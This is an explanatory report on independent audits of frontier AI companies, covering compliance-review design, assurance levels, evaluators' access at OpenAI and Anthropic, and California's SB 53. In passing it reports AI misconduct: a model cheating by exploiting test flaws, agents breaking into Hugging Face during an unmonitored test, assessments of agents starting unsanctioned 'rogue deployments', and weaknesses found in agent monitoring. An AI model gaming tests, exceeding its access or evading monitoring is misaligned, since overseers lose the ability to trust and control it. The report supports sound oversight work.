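| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist | Expertise against cost |
| What can the reviewer see? | High-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal reports, process documents and staff interviews | Also daily communications, system logs and test results | Confidence in the findings against the risk of leaks |
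| How does the reviewer judge compliance? | By the framework's own wording | With a short list of specific checks | With an extensive list of checks | Precision against preparation time |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; a summary for customers, industry bodies and government | A public summary; details for those groups | Public confidence against security and reputation |
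| What happens if the company has not complied? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It does so for a broader set of areas | Pressure to comply against flexibility |
| When does the review take place? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | Early detection against cost |

Homewood and colleagues think that leading companies could manage either of the first two levels in their first review. But outsiders would learn very little from the minimal version. Accountants would compare organisation charts with a loosely worded policy, and the company would announce only that they had done so. At Boeing, the charts showed that engineers had new supervisors, and only interviews revealed that some still reported to the old ones.

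No single kind of firm has all the skills an independent compliance review needs. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to review compliance and protect secrets but have little experience with the most advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have that experience, but they have done little compliance work and are less used to protecting secrets. Law firms are good at interviewing, and legal privilege can protect what staff tell them. That protection might encourage candour, but it could also help a company keep a bad result private. A joint team can fill these gaps as long as one firm takes responsibility for the conclusion.

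The company's response to a bad result largely determines whether the review affects its decisions. If managers have not agreed in advance which actions they would delay, they will have to decide while a product is waiting to launch. The paper suggests they define the key areas and possible delays before the review begins. Even then, they may rush an inadequate fix to resume work.

An annual review may also come too late. OpenAI released at least three major models in 2026, so a reviewer could discover a breach after the company had replaced the model. A review before each major release would catch the problem sooner, but companies would probably resist one that could delay a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, carry out shorter reviews after releases and serious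 incidents, and use automated monitoring for systems that change from day to day.

### Turning a promise into a test

Most promises in a framework are too general for a reviewer to check directly. Homewood and colleagues describe a method from finance and information technology that breaks each promise into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures. In their example, the objective is that a safety case stays accurate after the model is released. The controls include making two named people responsible for monitoring the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter, and meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random sample of controls and records whether the company has carried them out.

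Suppose a company promises to review every model above a capability threshold before release. The reviewer first has to settle what the words mean:

- Does an updated version of a model, or a variant for one customer, count as a separate model?
- Does a "review" require a signed recommendation from the body that the framework names, or would an informal message do?
- Does "release" mean a public launch, or the first time that anyone outside the company uses the model?

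For each release decision, the reviewer finds the signed recommendation and checks whether it is dated before the first outside use recorded in the system logs. The logs matter because staff could write a recommendation after the launch and backdate it.

Now suppose the company made 40 such decisions in a year and skipped the review in 4 of them (these figures are invented). A reviewer who picks 10 decisions at random will find at least one of the 4 with this probability:

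1 − C(36,10) ÷ C(40,10) ≈ 0.70

C(40,10) is the number of ways to choose 10 decisions from all 40, and C(36,10) is the number of ways to choose 10 from the 36 that went through review. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing every breach, about 30%. A sample of 20 raises the chance of finding at least one breach from about 70% to about 95%.

| Reviews skipped, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 10 | In a sample of 20 |
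|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | Over 99% |

A company that generally follows its framework might skip one review to release an important model sooner. If the company made 40 decisions, a random sample of 10 would miss the skipped review three times out of four. Sampling makes sense when there are thousands of records, but with only 40 decisions, the reviewer should check them all, or at least every decision about the most capable models.

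These percentages also hold only if the company's list is complete. If the company leaves off the 4 decisions, the reviewer can examine all the remaining 36 and find nothing wrong. The reviewer therefore also has to check the list against evidence that wasn't prepared for the review. Deployment logs and the models available to customers are good places to start, since every model found there should be on the list. Brundage and colleagues also propose protecting employees who report omissions and accounting for how the company has used its computing power, which could reveal large training runs that it had not disclosed.

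A company that passes all these checks has shown only that the reviews took place. The reviewer would have to interview the people who signed the recommendations to find out whether they had time to read the evidence.

### How much confidence an audit can support

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for something broader than a compliance review. Their auditors would check a company's claims and also compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

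| Level | Access and duration | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, without access to its internal workings; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Already |
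| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the internal workings of key systems; decision records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective use of test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
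| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 now for every frontier company and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They do not consider the two highest levels feasible yet, and their dates for reaching them depend on large investments in research. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

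A compliance review improves most between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, so they cannot tell whether staff did what the documents describe. At AAL-2, they could confirm that the company followed its procedure for a particular release. The sampling test fits this level because auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They would need AAL-3 before they could expect to catch a company that hid major decisions.

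An AAL-1 audit can also be accurate but misleading, because it covers only one system. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a well-controlled product while the company runs something riskier elsewhere. Auditors examining OpenAI's public products in June 2026 might have found nothing wrong, because the models that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later were in an internal test.

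Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. The levels are also preliminary. The paper recommends measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would be a good way to test the levels.

### Secrecy, cost and immature standards

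AI companies have good reason to worry about giving reviewers access. A reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights or trains its models, which would be valuable to a thief or a competitor. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers third parties in general, but any outsider with access adds some risk.

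Other industries have developed ways to reduce this risk. A company can have reviewers read sensitive papers in a supervised room and work on monitored company computers. It can also record every file they open and divide the work so that no reviewer sees everything. Newer methods would let reviewers run tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one of these methods, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

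Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or think a confidentiality agreement forbids them to speak. Reviewers can offer anonymous surveys and private interviews, and managers can tell staff exactly what they may share. General encouragement to be open would probably not be enough at OpenAI after the dismissals of October 2026.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The upper figure for AAL-1 is not much more than the top salary OpenAI advertised for its head of Preparedness. But a small developer might struggle to pay even for AAL-1, and senior staff at any company have to take time away from other work. A company can reduce the burden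 by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by doing an internal review first to find the easy problems.

The lack of mature standards is harder to fix. There are no agreed, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that criteria that are too rigid could lead auditors to follow a checklist and miss the real risks, while criteria that are too loose could let companies pick whichever auditor will give a favourable opinion. The paper proposes an independent body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. This body would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

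A compliance reviewer has less need for industry standards, because the company's framework already provides the criteria. But judging a company by its own criteria rewards vague promises. Homewood and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's statement that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". The company could instead say which sources it will consult about new measures, how it will choose among them, and who is responsible for putting them in place. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers list every promise that was too vague to check. If the company published this list with the overall result, readers could tell whether it had followed a strict framework or a loose one that it could hardly break.

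### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A reviewer who wants to work for the same company again has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The law there required these plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

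About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year, which was enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Plants that hired their own auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, which often was not.
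- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing the visits.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been more accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. When engineers measured the same plants, 59% of their readings were above the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant could pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

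With the four changes, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly with the changes than without them. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Misreporting was still widespread while plants hired their own auditors. Accreditation for AI auditors may therefore achieve little if companies still choose who audits them.

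Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Leading AI evaluators may also care more about their reputations than a small firm selling cheap pollution readings does. But they have another reason to please the company, because they need its permission to examine the next model. Replacing the company's fees with donations would not change this, since donors cannot give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. To remove the conflict of interest, someone other than the company would have to choose the reviewer, and the company would have to admit whoever they chose.

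Brundage and colleagues listed several other possible sources of money, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. They did not recommend one, but wanted progress by the end of 2026. Randomly assigning reviewers would be difficult for now because, by their estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. An independent body could instead choose from a short list of qualified reviewers and set the fee. Anthropic already has a limited version of this, in which its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports.

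Having a second team repeat part of the review would be easier to copy. The team could recheck the dates for 5 of the 40 release decisions, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. This would work less well for judgements, such as whether a safeguard was sufficient, because two honest reviewers could disagree.

More truthful reports may also have less effect on AI companies than they had on the plants. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, so the owners knew that an accurate report could bring a severe penalty. An AI company that commissions its own review may face no penalty for a bad result unless it has agreed to one in advance.

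## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see?

Until recently, AI companies mostly gave outside evaluators a nearly finished model to test shortly before its launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described third-party assessments as evaluations of the company's models. In 2026, evaluators began working inside the companies, reading internal records and interviewing staff. METR did most of this work, under terms that varied widely between assessments.

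| Assessment | Staff and time | Access | Scope, and who set it | Who could redact | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR staff; covers 16 February to 16 March | The best internal models of four companies, with their raw reasoning; answers about internal use and monitoring | METR designed it to assess the risk from agents inside the companies | Each company, for its own non-public information | An industry-wide report in May |
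| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR staff, working remotely | Two versions of the model; its raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | METR chose the tests | OpenAI, which also had to approve the text | A summary in June |
| Hugging Face investigation | Three investigators; six days on site | Records of what the agents did | OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry into the agents' behaviour | OpenAI | A report in August |
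| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | One researcher from each body; 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | OpenAI; the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | A short summary in October of a 61-page internal report |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | METR staff; 12 August to 29 October | Data on training and computing power, results of unreleased models, staff interviews | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic, for any non-public information | A report in November without most of the key evidence |

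### From four companies' models to OpenAI's own systems

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and explained how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

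METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information could appear in the public version. No company could veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw without a public announcement until it approved its first disclosure, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its private report.

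METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. This admission is a good reason to trust METR's honesty, but it is also a reason to treat a lack of criticism in the report with some caution.

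Money is probably not the cause, since METR needs the companies' permission to look rather than their funding. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and tokens (credits for running their models). In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was closer to the older kind of testing. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often, by exploiting flaws in the tests, that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still judged that the model fell short of the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework,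 but this check on OpenAI's finding relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which its models misbehaved during internal use. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches small deceptions would probably notice a larger one. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was not monitoring. METR had seen only the incidents that OpenAI had caught and chosen to share. METR had warned in its post that testing before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

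OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

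The August investigation gave the public its first account of the Hugging Face attack from outside the companies involved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The three researchers examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. A compliance reviewer would also have asked what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand, including from the two employees' warnings.

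The pilot at OpenAI in July and August gave outside evaluators the deepest access to a company's systems. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. CNA reported on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the pilot ended, that the researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

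Publishing only a summary was reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker. But that risk doesn't explain why the evaluators could not disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything from the summary. They said they expected more transparency in future. The risk also doesn't explain why the fixes went unverified, because OpenAI could have let the same two evaluators return to test them without publishing the results. The evaluators examined the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so by October the findings described an older system.

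According to METR's list of its work, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March, and had also found several new weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise. At both companies, one or two outsiders found problems within three weeks that the staff who built the systems had apparently missed.

### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

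Anthropic has let METR review parts of its Risk Reports and of its earlier reports on sabotage by its models. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted text and commented publicly on what Anthropic had taken out (METR, 2026).

In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the answers to provide much evidence about the overall risk. This public disagreement concerned a document on which Anthropic bases decisions under its framework. However, much of the evidence behind the section was not public, and METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic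 was right to leave that evidence out.

In the autumn METR studied the same subject again with much better access. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") explains why internal access mattered. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, but METR's equivalent figure was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

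METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report with other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders could not have established this from published documents alone. Cotra, who was not part of the team, wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her comment.

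She was giving a personal judgement, not a formal finding, and readers can't easily test it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, who now leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could also give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious for anyone worried about the pace of AI. But because Anthropic also had a commercial reason to redact the details, outsiders cannot tell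 whether the safety reason alone would have been enough. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

### The September pledges

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

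Neither company had to define that phrase. Apollo Research, one of the evaluation firms that later signed with OpenAI, has a demanding version of it. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* ("OpenAI welcomes six evaluators from Apollo Research"), Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as an employee to all relevant data, logs and documents, so they can do their work even if the developer tries to hide something unfavourable.

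Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control during negotiations over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed its own minimum terms, which were private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

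Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Under its conditions, evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the removed material.

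Reports differ on how Anthropic restricts METR's use of customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (how the models are designed). CNA describes all three as off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes them as information that Anthropic can remove from publications. An evaluator who has seen secret information can take it into account even if they can't publish it. Under either account, METR can't publish a finding that depends on how a model is designed.

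METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, is in this tier.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
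- The third is METR's, with employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. The terms of the lowest tier are similar to those under which METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. When a company mentions its "independent evaluators", it may mean people who cannot publish without its consent.

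### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table is based on the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo, which thezvi quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
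| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Public and unreleased models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of training and tests, monitoring records | One training run |
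| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |

The assessors have some freedom within their subjects. METR will set its own priorities for the training run and decide which searches and experiments to carry out. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly and analyse internal incidents. The two have agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

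Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months and write two reports, which will also list the questions they could not answer. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Similarly, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is embarrassing. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the summer pilot.

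Under the most unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or if Apollo can establish the point independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff turned off a monitor during part of a training run. Apollo can report this if the gap appears in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

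Attestation sensibly gives a company the chance to correct mistakes before they appear in print, since employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes see only part of a decision. The rule does little harm where a system keeps good records, but more where there are none, for example if a manager pressed somebody to drop an objection in a meeting. In such cases the company decides whether a fact about its own conduct can become public. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, but readers will not know whether OpenAI refused because the claim was false or because it was true.

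Apollo can also speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule prevents employees with complaints, who are the most likely to make such an approach, from doing so in confidence.

OpenAI says it developed its protocols with the assessors to protect the "independence and integrity" of their work as well as its own confidentiality. Goodfire is the hardest case for conflicts of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible buyer is still an awkward client for an independent assessor. Goodfire's work is also meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks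 this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work could be valuable, but it tells the public less about whether to trust OpenAI, even though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

### Do these agreements keep Altman's promise?

Altman promised employee-like access, but the agreements do not provide it. Employees can normally talk to any colleague and read internal messages on Slack, which none of the assessors can use. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's descriptions are consistent with this, since they mention conversations with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR.

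Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that outside evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access in his last week at OpenAI. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI, but their criticism is based on published terms that anyone can compare with the pledge.

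OpenAI answers that this is only a first phase. A spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which may well require less than Altman asked for. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

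AI companies have good reason to want confidentiality. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could learn both companies' secrets. METR also disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

However, a company can guard against leaks and still give assessors much wider access. If an assessor already works on an OpenAI computer and OpenAI reviews the report for secrets, a list of approved employees adds little protection and mainly affects which problems the assessor hears about. OpenAI would have a better argument for keeping assessors out of Slack, where the messages they need are mixed with others about unrelated products and customers, but it could give them only the channels used by the teams they are assessing.

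Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is largely right. The assessors will test claims about models, monitors and alignment tests, but they won't check whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed a release or whether staff finished the Safeguards Report first.

Transluce comes closest to checking compliance. It will see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, and a planned second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce will be able to check compliance only if OpenAI shows it records of particular decisions instead of just describing the process. OpenAI says it is in a first phase, and both this second assessment and the final scope of METR's second assessment will be fair tests of that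 claim.

### The same questions for Anthropic

Anthropic's terms are closer to the original pledge. The company has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on misalignment risks, and it has fewer ways to control what METR writes.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can they assess? | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A particular subject for each assessor |
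| Whom can they talk to? | Staff generally, with Anthropic's encouragement | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Can they publish what staff tell them? | Yes, subject to narrow redactions | For Apollo, only with attestation or independent evidence |
| Can they discuss redactions? | Yes, and they can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Who chose them? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
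| Does anyone check compliance with the framework? | METR could, since its subject includes Anthropic's practices | Not in the first phase |

Anthropic has the larger advantage in the last row, but it has not yet been shown in practice. METR could ask whether the Responsible Scaling Officer really examined the evidence before approving Claude Opus 5.5, or whether staff dropped an awkward result from a Risk Report, but it has so many questions to choose from that it may not get to these. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His company sells security services, but his point about numbers is sound, because six people who also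 have to design their own tests will not read most of what Anthropic's staff write.

A bank also cannot choose its inspectors or dismiss them. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and decides who moves up a tier, so METR has the same reason to preserve good relations that it described in May. METR nevertheless criticized the February Risk Report and found in November that the August report understated the acceleration, which suggests that this incentive has not made it timid.

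The November report came from a separate agreement that Anthropic and METR had begun earlier in the year, so it does not show how the October terms will work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information under the earlier agreement, but now it has to justify each redaction by one of a few categories. Many of the figures it removed in November would not obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so METR's first report on the new terms should contain much more of its evidence. If Anthropic again removes most of it, METR will be able to say publicly that it disagrees.

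## What can the law make a company show?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the assessors who work inside them and limited what those assessors can see. A legislature can demand information that a company would rather keep private, and a court can order the company to hand over records. California was the first American state to directly regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models. Its governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Most of the law's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

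### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but only large ones need a risk framework.

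A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duty to comply matters most because, since 2026, a company that ignores its framework breaks the law as well as a promise to the public.

The law lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law does not limit how high a threshold may be or specify what the company must do when a model reaches it. The state can hold a company to a promise to halt development, but a company that promises only to consider halting does not have to halt.

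When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can contain all of this. The duty applies only when a company makes a model available to others, so it doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

A company can change its framework without permission. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. If this rule had applied in May 2025 and Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard was material, Anthropic would have had to justify the change, but it could have waited until about three weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4.

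The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its framework. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the framework itself, but not statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach of these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company that needs a framework, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a company might find it cheaper to pay one penalty than to delay an important model. But the investigation and publicity could cost it far more than the penalty.

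### What the state learns and the public does not

Large developers must send some information to California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles AI incidents under the law. Most of what they send stays confidential.

| Information | What the public receives | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|
| The framework and changes to it | The text, with an explanation of any redactions | The same |
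| Risk assessments of a released model | A summary, usually in the system card | The same |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Nothing | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | Anonymised, combined information once a year, from 2027 | A report within 15 days of discovery |
| Employees' reports to the Attorney General | Anonymised, combined information once a year, from 2027 | The reports themselves |
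| Records of whether staff followed the framework | Nothing | Nothing, unless the Attorney General investigates |

The summaries about internal use are the most valuable addition, because outsiders otherwise learn very little about unreleased models. However, companies write the summaries, and SB 53 does not provide for inspectors to check them.

The law exempts the summaries, incident reports and employee reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. This is sensible for details that could help an attacker, but there is less reason to hide whether a company filed its reports on time, which outsiders could use as a simple check on compliance.

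A company also has to report only what the law defines as a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

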